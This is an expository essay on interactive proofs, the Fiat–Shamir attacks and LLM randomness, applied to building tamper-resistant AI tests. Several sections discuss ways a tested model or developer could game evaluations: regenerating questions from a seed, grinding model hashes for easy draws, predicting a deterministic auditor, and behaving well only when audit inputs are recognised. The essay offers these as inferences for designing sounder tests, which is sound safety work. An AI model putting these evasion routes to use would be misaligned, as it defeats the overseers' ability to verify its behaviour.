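Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that keeping the coin secret is not essential. Any claim that has a proof with private coins also has one with public coins, in which the verifier shows the prover each coin as soon as it has tossed it. The verifier must ask different questions, though, because a prover that sees the coin in the graph protocol can repeat it.

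For graphs, the new questions are about counting pairs. Each pair consists of a relabelled version of G0 or G1 and one symmetry of that version, meaning a relabelling that leaves its list of lines unchanged. The ring has 60 versions with 12 symmetries each, and the two triangles have 10 versions with 72 symmetries each. Both give 720 pairs, as does any other graph with six points. The total is therefore 1,440 pairs if G0 and G1 are not isomorphic, but only 720 if they are, because isomorphic graphs have the same relabelled versions.

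The prover must now convince the verifier that the set of pairs is large. The verifier randomly chooses a rule that sorts all conceivable pairs into 2,880 slots, then announces the rule and one slot. The prover must produce a pair from the set that falls in that slot, along with the relabelling that shows where the pair came from. Such a pair exists at least 37.5 per cent of the time if the set contains 1,440 pairs, and at most 25 per cent of the time if it contains 720. Over enough rounds, the verifier can reliably distinguish these rates.

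The prover sees all the coins before it answers, but by then they can't help it, because the two graphs already determine how many pairs there are. What matters is that the coins are unpredictable until the prover has committed itself to whatever they test. In the original protocol, that means until it has answered. The verifier can safely announce each coin after the answer, since the next coin is a new one. (Coins that a public function computes from the prover's own messages are riskier, because the prover can compute them too.)

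Public coins can require far more computation from the honest prover. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, note that Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion increases the prover's running time super-polynomially, meaning faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The graph example gives an idea of why. With private coins, the prover compares the shuffled graph with two others, whereas with public coins, a straightforward prover searches all the pairs for one in the named slot. For graphs with 20 points, there are about 5 × 10^18 pairs. AI models have limited computing power, so a tester has a practical reason to keep the coins private even where the theory allows public ones.

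### Training a verifier

The graph protocol needs a mathematically exact claim and a hand-designed verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, tried to train the verifier instead. They rewarded a weak neural network, the verifier, for deciding correctly, and a stronger one, the prover, for getting its claims accepted, whether true or false.

They prove that, in an idealised version of this game, a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover then responds to it. The game is idealised partly because the theorem requires each side to be judged on its worst case, whereas machine learning normally improves the average.

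In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. The researchers chose graphs that limited how well the verifier could do alone. When the verifier could question the prover, it learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly. Its performance did not improve when the prover sent a single message and the verifier could ask nothing, or when there were two provers. The researchers attribute this mainly to the task, which has an easy interactive solution in which the verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for the corresponding point in the other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which protocol is best in general, but it shows that a network can learn to ask useful questions.

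Their second task was to judge whether a Python program met a specification written in ordinary language. For each programming problem, they took two human solutions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The researchers trained both over eight rounds, each time on the attempts in which the verifier had decided correctly.

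All the protocols improved on a verifier trained alone. Those that let the verifier question one or two provers did best, raising accuracy by around 11 per cent. Part of this gain probably reflects a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone rejected too many programs from the start, and the training method made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the correct ones during training, its accuracy rose considerably, while the accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. They also counted the programs that a verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, which is closer to what soundness requires than average accuracy is. Most protocols reduced this number, and the corrected training reduced it further for every protocol.

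The graph protocol is sound against every possible prover, whereas a trained verifier has been trained only against the provers that its training produced. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their method, in its current form, as a guarantee of safety. They add that it involves training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

Self-proving models, which Gozon and Tian also describe, avoid the problem of a trained verifier. The verifier is a program that someone has proved sound by hand, and only the model is trained. Let ε be the share of typical inputs on which the model fails to convince the verifier, and δ the highest chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The model is then correct on at least 1 − ε − δ of typical inputs. If it convinces the verifier 95 per cent of the time and δ is 1 per cent, at least 94 per cent of its answers are correct. More usefully, the verifier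 accepts a wrong answer to any particular question at most 1 per cent of the time. A benchmark score is an average, so it gives no assurance about a particular answer. But someone has to write the verifier, and many questions people ask chatbots are too vague for that.

### Checking a developer's statistics

Many safety tests estimate a rate, such as how often a model's outputs are harmful. This is expensive if people have to judge the outputs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can make the model's owner do most of the work without trusting the owner.

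The number of evaluations the auditor needs depends on the margin g between the errors it should tolerate and those it should catch. If it should accept a claimed rate within 1 percentage point of the truth and reject one off by more than 2, then g = 0.01. An auditor working alone needs on the order of 1/g², or 10,000, evaluations. With the owner's help, it needs on the order of 1/g, or 100, while the owner performs the 10,000.

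In the simplest version, the owner evaluates all the sampled outputs and reports each result. The auditor checks that their average matches the claimed one, then picks some outputs at random and evaluates them again. The owner must send its reports before it learns which ones the auditor will check. If the reported average is wrong by 1 percentage point, at least 1 per cent of the reports must be false. The chance that 300 random checks miss all of them is at most 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

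Couteau and colleagues also describe a version in which the owner reports only totals. Suppose four of eight outputs are harmful, two in each half of the list, but the owner claims only three are. The auditor secretly picks one of the eight outputs at random. The owner must state a count for each half, and the counts must add up to three, so at least one is false. The auditor then reveals which half contains its output, and the owner splits that half's count in the same way, until only the chosen output is left and the auditor evaluates it. Each run of this procedure has at least a 1 in 8 chance of exposing the error, however the owner distributes it, and 35 runs miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If the owner knew the auditor's choice in advance, it could always put the false count in the other half. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the error and not on the length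 of the list, although with only eight outputs the auditor could simply evaluate them all.

This version also allows for graders who disagree. If the owner's and the auditor's graders give opposite verdicts on up to 3 per cent of outputs, the protocol works as long as g is more than twice that (6 percentage points). This could seriously limit precision when judgements about harm are contested.

The number of inputs the auditor needs also depends on where they come from. If they are records of real use, which the auditor can collect but not choose, it still needs about 1/g² of them, although it has to evaluate only about 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid collecting that many unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. If a public program generates the inputs from random numbers, the auditor needs to generate only about 1/g inputs. The parties can fix the model, the program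 and the scoring rules, and then take the random numbers from a later lottery draw. The owner evaluates this public set once, and any number of auditors can check the results. The lottery works as a public coin for choosing the inputs, but each auditor must still make private choices for its own checks.

A certificate based on generated inputs applies only to such inputs. How well it applies to real use depends on the total variation distance between generated and real inputs, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event, from 0 to 1. If the distance is 0.02, the certified rate could be wrong by a further 2 percentage points in real use. For a group that makes up 10 per cent of the generated inputs, the guarantee on that group's rate weakens by as much as 50 points. The protocols do not measure this distance. They also assume the owner does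 not change the model after learning which inputs the auditor will use.

### Claims that depend on human judgement

Checking some claims requires many human judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, ICML 2026) gives the example of an AI model that has written a long legal contract. Whether the contract is correct depends on a person's opinion of every passage, and collecting all these opinions would cost too much. Computer scientists treat the person as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings a proof can't use. The classical theorems don't apply here because they assume that the whole computation has an explicit mathematical description.

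Research on this problem has therefore focused on debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Debate assumes that the models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues tried to use only one prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that this is impossible for some claims. If the result depends on each of many unpredictable answers from the oracle, the verifier has to check them all.

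One of Chen and colleagues' solutions is for robust computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover first commits to a complete list of questions and answers using a Merkle hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint that lets it reveal single entries later but not alter them. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result if the list is correct. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random and asks the person those questions. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, on the order of 1/ε checks will probably find a wrong one. If fewer are wrong, they can't change the result. With ε at 1 per cent, a few hundred judgements are enough, whether the list has ten thousand entries or a million.

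A prover with enough computing power could break the fingerprint, so Chen and colleagues also designed a proof that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power. This proof takes more work, particularly when some questions depend on the answers to others. In a simpler design, the prover could wait to see which entries the verifier asked for and then choose among several lists that matched those entries. The proof prevents this by requiring the prover to send checksums of its lists at the start.

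The other solution drops the requirement of robustness but needs an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial, a kind of algebraic formula. The verifier then needs to ask the oracle only one question. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so if the prover's answers are wrong anywhere, checking one random point will almost certainly reveal it. A database can be written as such a polynomial, but it is hard to see how human judgement could be.

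Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few answers means little. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges but helps little when every item matters. Suppose one bad clause invalidates a contract of 1,000 clauses, and nine people judge each clause. Changing five of the 9,000 answers can reverse the result, so ε is less than 1 in 1,800 and the verifier needs about 1,800 checks, which is more than one per clause.

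### Why dispositions are harder to prove

A prover with a false claim fails the graph protocol because it lacks the information to answer. Passing therefore certifies the claim and shows that the prover can tell the two graphs apart. A prover that has this ability could still fail, so a developer can't use this kind of test to prove that a model is unable to design a weapon.

In a propensity test, a model that misleads its users may know the honest answer and can give it whenever it suspects a test. In the graph test, by contrast, a prover with a false claim cannot reliably give the right answer, because it cannot tell which graph was shuffled.

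A disposition is also hard to state as a claim. "These graphs are not isomorphic" is true or false of two fixed objects, but "this model does not mislead its users" covers situations that no one has listed, depends on what counts as misleading, and includes what the model does when it sees no sign of a check. Couteau and colleagues' method can certify a narrower claim, for example that at most 2 per cent of the model's answers to inputs generated by a given program are misleading under a given scoring rule. But in their protocols the prover is the model's owner, and the random checks catch an owner who misreports what the model did. If the model behaves well because it recognises the audit inputs, the owner's report will be accurate, so the claim will pass.

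## When the tester's random choices can be computed in advance: the attacks on Fiat–Shamir

The verifier in the graph protocol has to be present throughout, and someone who reads the transcript later can't tell whether it really tossed its coins. Many applications need a proof that the prover writes once and anyone can check at any time. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed making such proofs by computing the verifier's random choices with a public formula. The prover can compute these choices too, and in 2025 cryptographers showed that this can be enough to prove a false claim in a kind of proof system used in practice.

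### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

The Fiat–Shamir method works for public-coin protocols, where the verifier's random messages are called challenges. It replaces each challenge with the output of a hash function, a fixed public procedure that turns any text into a number of a set length. Changing one character of the text gives a number that looks unrelated to the original number. The prover computes each challenge by hashing its claim together with everything it has sent so far. A reader of the finished proof computes the same hashes and checks the prover's answers against them.

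The prover can't easily fit its message to the challenge, because a new message produces a new challenge. But it can try many messages in private. Suppose a false claim survives a live challenge with probability 2^-20, or about one in a million. A prover that hashes 2^20 different first messages has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. If each attempt instead succeeds with probability 2^-128, even 2^60 attempts give it only a 2^-68 chance.

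Cryptographers usually justify the method by treating the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary box that gives a fresh random number for each new text and the same number again for a repeated text. No one can learn anything about the output for a text except by submitting that text. Pointcheval and Stern proved in 1996 that Fiat–Shamir signatures are secure under this assumption. But a real hash function is a short program that people can copy into other programs.

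Suppose a protocol is deliberately flawed so that the verifier accepts any claim if the prover's first message is a program that outputs the challenge when run on that same message. This flaw is harmless with a live verifier, who picks a long random challenge only after receiving the program. Under Fiat–Shamir, the challenge is the hash of the first message, so the prover can send the hash function's code. Running that code on the first message outputs the challenge, and the verifier accepts.

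In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003), Goldwasser and Kalai proved that some identification schemes are secure with a live verifier but produce insecure signatures whichever hash function is used. But for two decades, all the known examples were protocols that researchers had designed to fail.

### A program that contains its own challenge

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked an ordinary protocol based on GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. GKR lets a computer check the result of a long calculation much faster than by repeating it. It starts from the claimed outputs and works back to the inputs layer by layer, using random challenges to combine many values into one.

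Suppose a program has two outputs, a and b, and the prover claims that both are 0. The verifier picks a random number t and checks that

a(1 − t) + bt = 0.

If the claim is false, this equation holds for at most one value of t. With a million possible values, the prover has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

Under Fiat–Shamir, a dishonest prover can write a program that contains the hash function. The program computes the t that the hash will produce for the claim that both outputs are 0, and then outputs a = t and b = t − 1. These can't both be 0, so the claim is false, but the combined value, t(1 − t) + (t − 1)t, is always 0. If t is 7, for example, the outputs are 7 and 6, and the combined value is 7 × (−6) + 6 × 7 = 0. The rest of the proof only has to establish that the combined value is 0, which is true, so the prover can complete it honestly. Since t depends on the program's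 text, the program has to reproduce its own text to compute t, and programmers know how to write programs that do this.

The attack can also be hidden. For any program and any chosen output, Khovratovich and colleagues could write a second program that behaves identically to the first, and then "prove" that the second program gives that output. Running the second program would reveal nothing wrong.

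Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack to systems that first convert a program into a set of equations and then prove that the equations have a solution. Variants of two such systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. Fenzi also proved that deriving the first challenge from a hash of the equations, rather than of the program that generates them, removes the weakness that the conversion introduces. Any weakness that the proof system already had remains. Another possible defence is to use a challenge function too complex for the permitted programs to contain.

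Cryptographers disagree about how worrying this is. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the vulnerable cases highly contrived, though he adds that the result rules out any general proof that Fiat–Shamir is secure. Fenzi describes the protocols as natural and stresses that an adversary often writes the program. Both descriptions are fair, because the protocol is ordinary but the program has to be built for the attack. The attack doesn't break the hash function, and a prover can't use it to lie about a program that someone else wrote without the attack in mind. It also fails against a live verifier, because the program can't compute in advance the number that the verifier will pick.

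Ordinary mistakes can also make a challenge predictable. A security audit of one deployed verifier found that the final challenge did not depend on all of the prover's messages. A dishonest prover could therefore compute the challenge first, then choose the messages it did not depend on to fit it and forge a proof. The developers have since fixed the fault.

### Prediction resistance

A random number generator can have a similar weakness. Most software uses a deterministic procedure to expand a short secret seed into a long series of numbers. The generator keeps an internal state, which it updates each time it produces output. Anyone who learns that state can compute the later outputs.

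NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a property called prediction resistance in its standard for such generators. A generator has it at a given moment if someone who knew its earlier state can't distinguish its later output from ideal random numbers. This requires the generator to take in fresh entropy, which is unpredictable input from an outside source such as thermal noise in a circuit, just before it produces the output. The counterpart property, backtracking resistance, protects past outputs from someone who learns the current state.

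The standard measures unpredictability by min-entropy, which is −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability of the most likely value. A fair coin has 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 84 per cent of the time has only a quarter of a bit, because an opponent who always guesses heads is usually right. Prediction resistance requires at least as many fresh bits as the generator's security strength, which is 128, 192 or 256 bits. According to NIST's 2025 guidance on building generators, fresh input from a second generator does not guarantee prediction resistance, because an opponent may know that generator's state too.

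A 2026 patch by Biggers removes prediction resistance from part of the Linux kernel. Biggers calls the feature impractical because the generator needs fresh entropy for every request. That objection is reasonable for a computer that needs random numbers constantly, but an AI test may need only a few thousand, so its tester can collect fresh entropy for every request.

### Test generators and auditor models

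None of this research is about AI tests, and the cases that follow are inferences from it rather than reports of actual cheating.

A program that generates test questions often takes a seed, which researchers may publish so that others can reproduce the test. A tested model that can run code could use the published seed to generate the questions itself. Keeping the seed secret helps only if there are too many possible seeds to try. Suppose the tester picks a seed between 1 and 1,000, and the generator uses it to draw questions from a bank of 1,000. After seeing the first question, the model can run the generator with every seed. On average, about one wrong seed will give the same first question by chance, but the second question will almost always rule it out. The model can then compute the rest of the test. If the generator took in fresh randomness before each draw, the first two questions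 would not help the model predict the third.

A tester might instead compute the seed from a hash of the submitted model, so that the developer can't know the questions while training it. This is Fiat–Shamir applied to testing, and the developer can exploit it by trying again. Suppose the developer has prepared the model for only half the questions in the bank, and it must answer ten random ones correctly. It passes one draw in 1,024. But the developer can make thousands of changes to the model that are too small to affect its behaviour, and each gives a new hash and a new draw. With 5,000 variants, the chance that at least one passes is over 99 per cent, and the developer only has to compute hashes to find it.

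Some testers use a language model, called an auditor, to ask adaptive questions. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates. If the tester turns off this randomness, the auditor always picks the most likely word, and its next question is a function of the transcript, like a Fiat–Shamir challenge. A tested model that could run the same auditor with the same instructions could try several answers and give the one that led to the easiest question.

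Few tested models could run a second large model in the middle of a conversation, but they may not need to, because a small change in the input usually alters an auditor's question less than it alters a hash. A tested model that resembles the auditor, perhaps because the same company trained both, might guess the subject of the next question without running anything. Turning the sampling noise back on would make the exact wording harder to predict, but the subject might still be easy to guess.

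### Asking a language model to pick at random

Language models are bad at choosing at random, which weakens the obvious remedy of telling the auditor to pick its subjects that way. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) cast Google's Gemini models as a security guard choosing which of four servers to inspect. In each of 1,024 separate requests, they told the model to give every server an equal chance so that an attacker could not exploit its choices. An attacker who knows the model's habits will target the server it inspects least often. If that server's share of inspections is m, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − m, which is 75 per cent if the choices are even.

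Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 99.9 per cent. The model inspected server C about 70 per cent of the time and B about 30 per cent, and almost never inspected A or D. To deter an attack on it, the penalty would have to be more than a thousand times the gain, compared with four times if the guard chose each server with equal probability. For Gemini 3 Flash, the least predictable of the three models, the figure was still 96.6 per cent. The attacker in this experiment was a calculation, not a model, so the result shows only how exploitable the choices are.

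Language models have difficulty simulating even a coin toss. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models to toss a fair coin 50 times in each of several languages, with their reasoning switched off. GPT 5.1 answered heads 84 per cent of the time in English but 54 per cent in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered tails in English and heads in French. If the verifier in the graph protocol let GPT 5.1 toss its coins in English, a prover with a false claim could answer "G0" every time and pass all 20 rounds about 3 per cent of the time, instead of once in a million. The verifier would need 80 rounds to bring that chance back down to one in a million.

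Most of the models did better when asked for a four-digit PIN, although 50 samples are too few to tell whether a model uses all 10,000 codes equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept repeating the same code.

Larger samples and other tasks give similar results. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for numbers from 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When a model instead produced all 1,000 numbers in one response, the median pass rate was only 7 per cent. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), most models gave only two or three different numbers when asked for one from 1 to 10.

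The bias can affect tests that a model writes. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models writing multiple-choice questions tended to make C the right answer. Zhao and colleagues told models to vary the position of the right answer evenly in medical questions, but the models still strongly preferred certain positions. A tested model that knew the favoured letter could score above chance without knowing any medicine.

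Much of the problem seems to come from post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the assistant version of the open model OLMo3-7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 per cent, compared with 13 per cent before post-training. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) also reviews evidence that post-training is a main cause. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, more capable models tended to be more repetitive.

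Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more varied, did not solve the problem in Gu and colleagues' experiments. Showing a model all its earlier picks made the overall frequencies more even, but the model then avoided repeating recent picks, which an opponent can also exploit. The patterns differ between models, and *FLIPS* (2026) uses them to identify which model produced a sequence. A tested model might in principle recognise its auditor in the same way.

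*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Misaki and Akiba in which the model first writes a random string and then uses it to make its choice. This can even out the choices, but the string still comes from the model, so a tester can't be sure how unpredictable it is. Taking the randomness from an outside source is safer. Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models can usually convert a random number they are given into a choice with the right probabilities, although they may fail if the conversion is complicated. An ordinary program can both generate the number and use it to choose the subject of the next question, leaving the auditor to write the question.

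### Drawing a test that others can check

A good random source protects the tester from prediction, but outsiders also need to know that the tester didn't pick a convenient test and call it random. The tester can show this with a commitment, which fixes a choice in advance without revealing it. The following procedure is an inference from the cryptography:

1. The tester takes a secret 256-bit number from a physical random source. It publishes one hash of this number, the question bank and the rule for drawing questions.
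2. The developer publishes a hash of the finished model, so that any later change would show.
3. Both wait for a public random number that neither controls, such as the lottery draw that Couteau and colleagues propose.
4. The tester hashes the secret number together with the lottery result to obtain the seed, and runs the test.
5. Afterwards the tester reveals the secret number, the bank and the rule. Anyone can check them against the first hash and repeat the draw.

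The developer can't compute the questions from the lottery result because it doesn't know the secret number. The number must be long, or the developer could work it out from the published hash by trying every possibility. The tester can't control which questions are drawn either, because it commits to the secret number before the lottery. The developer can't keep altering the model until it gets favourable questions, because it must also fix the model before the lottery.

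The main weakness is that the secret number could leak between the first step and the fourth. NIST advises applications to request random bits only for immediate use, because stored bits may be exposed. The tester should therefore keep the interval short. In an adaptive test, the tester can commit to a separate secret number for each question, so that a leak of one number does not reveal the others.

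The procedure can't stop a tester from passing its secrets to the developer. It also uses up the question bank, because the last step makes the bank public. A tester that wants to reuse the questions can instead have an independent auditor check the draw privately, but everyone else then has to trust that auditor.

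## Questioning separate copies: the two-prover proof

A tester with two provers can hide from each what it asks the other, as well as hiding its own coins and secrets, which are all it can hide from a single prover. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced this arrangement and compared it to the police checking an alibi. The two suspects may have worked hard on a joint story, but the police question them in separate rooms, and they can't foresee the questions.

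In the formal model, the provers have unlimited computing power. They may agree on any strategy beforehand and share random numbers, but once the questions begin, each sees only its own conversation with the verifier. The model was originally meant for cryptography. Many protocols relied on the unproven assumption that certain functions are hard to invert, and Ben-Or and colleagues replaced this assumption with physical separation of the provers. For example, a bank customer might prove her identity with two cards, using a machine that stops the cards from exchanging messages.

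Adding a second prover extends what a verifier can check from the claims in PSPACE to those in NEXP, the class of claims whose written proofs may be exponentially longer than the claims themselves. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved the two-prover result in 1991.

### The clause-and-variable game

A standard example, which Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz (2014), in *AM with Multiple Merlins*, describe, concerns logical formulas. The variables in a formula are either true or false. Each clause names three of them, as in "x or y or not z", and holds if at least one of its three parts is true. The provers claim that some assignment of values makes every clause hold. In each round:

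1. The verifier picks a clause at random, and then one of its three variables at random.
2. It sends the clause to one prover, which must return values for the three variables that make the clause hold.
3. It sends the variable to the other prover, which must return a value for it.
4. It rejects the claim if the clause fails or if the provers give different values for the variable they share.

If the claim is true, the provers can agree on a suitable assignment in advance and always pass.

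One example of a false claim is that some assignment to the variables x, y and z satisfies all eight possible clauses, from "x or y or z" to "not x or not y or not z". Every assignment fails exactly one of them. If the provers agree to make all three variables true, only "not x or not y or not z" fails. The verifier picks that clause one time in eight. The prover that receives it must then change the value of one variable, say x, without knowing which variable the other prover has received. One time in three, the other prover has received x, and the answers conflict. The verifier therefore catches the provers with probability 1/24 in each round.

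The general argument is much the same. The prover that receives the variable doesn't know the clause, so its possible answers in a round add up to one complete assignment. If every assignment fails at least a fraction e of the clauses, the verifier picks a failed clause with probability at least e. The other prover must then either break the clause or contradict the assignment on at least one of its three variables. The verifier therefore catches them with probability at least e/3. For e = 0.1, the provers survive 136 rounds with probability at most

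(1 − 0.1/3)^136 ≈ 0.01.

For e = 0.001, the same assurance takes about 13,800 rounds. Computer scientists reduce the number of rounds by first rewriting the formula so that, if it has no solution, every assignment fails a substantial share of the clauses. No comparable technique exists for questions in ordinary language, so one small contradiction in a story could go undetected for many rounds.

A single prover that received both questions would pass every round, because it could choose values that satisfy the clause and then repeat one of them. The questions also have to be related. Aaronson and colleagues proved that if the verifier draws them independently, using more provers gives at most a polynomial saving over using one.

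The verifier must also finish each round before it starts the next. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser describe a counterexample to their earlier assumption that asking all the questions together would be just as safe. In their game, each prover receives a random bit. A prover with a 1 must play 1, a prover with a 0 may play either number, and they win if they play different numbers. Their best chance of winning one round is 1/2, so their best chance of winning two independent rounds is 1/4. But if both rounds arrive together, each prover can play 0 in both rounds when it holds two zeros and 1 in both rounds otherwise, which wins both with probability 3/8. Later work proved that the chance of passing still falls exponentially as rounds are added when the questions arrive together, though it may fall more slowly.

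### Copies of a chatbot

Two copies of a chatbot have the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so they may tell the same lie without communicating. The theorem allows for this, because the provers may agree on everything in advance. Fortnow and colleagues proved that separate provers have the same power as one memoryless prover whose answers are all fixed before the questions begin. A model that receives each question in a fresh session is close to such a prover. The randomness in a chatbot's word choices doesn't help it cheat, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones and can't do better than the best of them.

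What the tester must prevent is one copy learning the other's question. In practice, this means that:

- each copy starts in a fresh session that contains nothing from the other's conversation;
- the copies have no shared memory, files or tools through which one could leave a message for the other;
- neither question reveals its partner.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a tester asks one copy of an agent for a full account of a task, and asks another whether the agent deleted a particular log. The second copy can infer from the question which part of the account the tester suspects. It could infer much less if the tester chose which detail to ask about at random from many in the task.

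A tester can also draw the questions for each copy independently and rely on chance for an overlap. Two random lists of 100 drawn from 10,000 details share at least one detail about 63 per cent of the time, and neither list contains any information about the other. Aaronson and colleagues proved that a version of the clause-and-variable game with independent lists works, provided that each list's length is around the square root of the formula's size.

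An outside tester may be unable to confirm that the copies are separate. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-prover protocol for software that reports that a formula has no solution. A written proof of this can be exponentially longer than the formula, but the verifier's running time grows only in proportion to the formula's length. In trials with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker. However, Czerner and colleagues warn that a verifier can't check whether provers are independent or memoryless, so they consider such protocols unsuitable where security is needed. Testers can enforce the separation by running the copies on their own machines, but if they use a company's interface, they have to trust the company to keep the copies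 separate.

### Rewinding a model

A tester can also get two provers from one conversation by saving the model's state, asking a question, restoring the state and asking a different question. The second answer can't depend on the first question, because the restored model has no record of it. This is impossible with a human suspect but easy with a language model, whose state consists of its weights and the conversation so far. Cryptographers call this rewinding and use it to define what it means for a machine to know a secret.

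Claus Schnorr's 1989 identification protocol lets someone prove that they know a secret number without revealing it. A toy version uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. The prover's secret is x = 7, and its public key is 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23.

1. The prover picks a random number r, say 6, and sends t = 2^6 = 64, or 18 modulo 23.
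2. The verifier sends a random challenge c, say 3.
3. The prover replies with s = r + cx = 6 + 21 = 27, or 5 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2^s equals t × 13^c. Modulo 23, both are 9.

Now restore the prover to its state after the first step and send the challenge 4. The reply is 6 + 28 = 34, or 1 modulo 11. Both replies contain the same r, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

x = (1 − 5) / (4 − 3) = −4 = 7 (modulo 11).

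Anyone who has correct answers to two different challenges from the same prover state can compute the secret. A prover that can't compute it can therefore have a correct answer ready for at most one challenge, and real systems have so many possible challenges that it would almost never receive that one. The proof that a prover must know the secret if it can pass reliably depends on the possibility of rewinding the prover to get a second answer, although the verifier does not rewind it in ordinary use.

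The same calculation shows why the prover needs a new r each time. The MIT course notes *Verification in ML* (Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand, 2026) use the example of a proof that two graphs are isomorphic. The prover sends a shuffled graph, and the verifier asks how it matches one of the two originals. If the prover used the same shuffled graph twice, the verifier could ask about a different original each time and work out the secret relabelling between them.

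The notes also describe rewinding the verifier. Someone who doesn't know the relabelling can guess the challenge, prepare for it, and restart the verifier whenever the guess is wrong. With two possible challenges this takes two attempts on average, and the finished transcript looks exactly like a real one. A published chatbot conversation has a similar weakness as evidence, because readers can't tell how many other attempts someone discarded.

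Two answers in ordinary language rarely establish what a model knows, because no equation like Schnorr's relates them. Repeated questioning can still provide a baseline. In one experiment in *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers asked models multiple-choice questions in a neutral setting and kept only those that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that made the model change its answer, and asked whether it would have given the new answer without help. The ten neutral runs show whether the reply is true, which the conversation alone does not reveal. Treating the neutral answers as the model's real belief assumes that it had no reason to lie in that setting.

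### Consistency tests on AI systems

Researchers have mostly cross-checked AI systems for mistakes rather than lies, in areas where individual answers are hard to verify. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed asking a model several questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known rule. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

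They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human, on positions without pawns or castling. Turning or mirroring the board makes no difference to such a position. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and its ratings of two equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 cases. A targeted search for failures found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did.

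OpenAI's language models were much less consistent when they forecast events. The probabilities GPT-4 gave to an event and its opposite added up to less than 80 per cent or more than 120 per cent in 10.9 per cent of pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 52.6 per cent. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make bail decisions, it refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it to the same 78 when the researchers made their criminal records worse.

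Fluri and colleagues suggest that such tests might also detect lies, since it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. But these models contradicted themselves even though they had no evident reason to lie. In the clause-and-variable game, one conflict is enough to reject the claim because honest provers never disagree. Honest chatbots sometimes disagree, so a tester has to compare rates of disagreement instead. Suppose honest copies conflict in 10 per cent of rounds and dishonest ones in 13 per cent. Telling these rates apart, with a 1 per cent chance of error either way, takes about 2,400 rounds, compared with 136 in the game.

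*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, the trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-mini contradicted itself on 58 per cent of pairs of an event and its opposite, in questions from forecasting sites. A pair counted as a contradiction if it was at least as bad as giving the event 50 per cent and its opposite 60 per cent.

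Among the models tested, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, partly because better models do better at both, but the link varied between checks. For conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions. For events and their opposites, it was −0.36 on another set, so the more consistent models were, if anything, less accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to agree with one another made them more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

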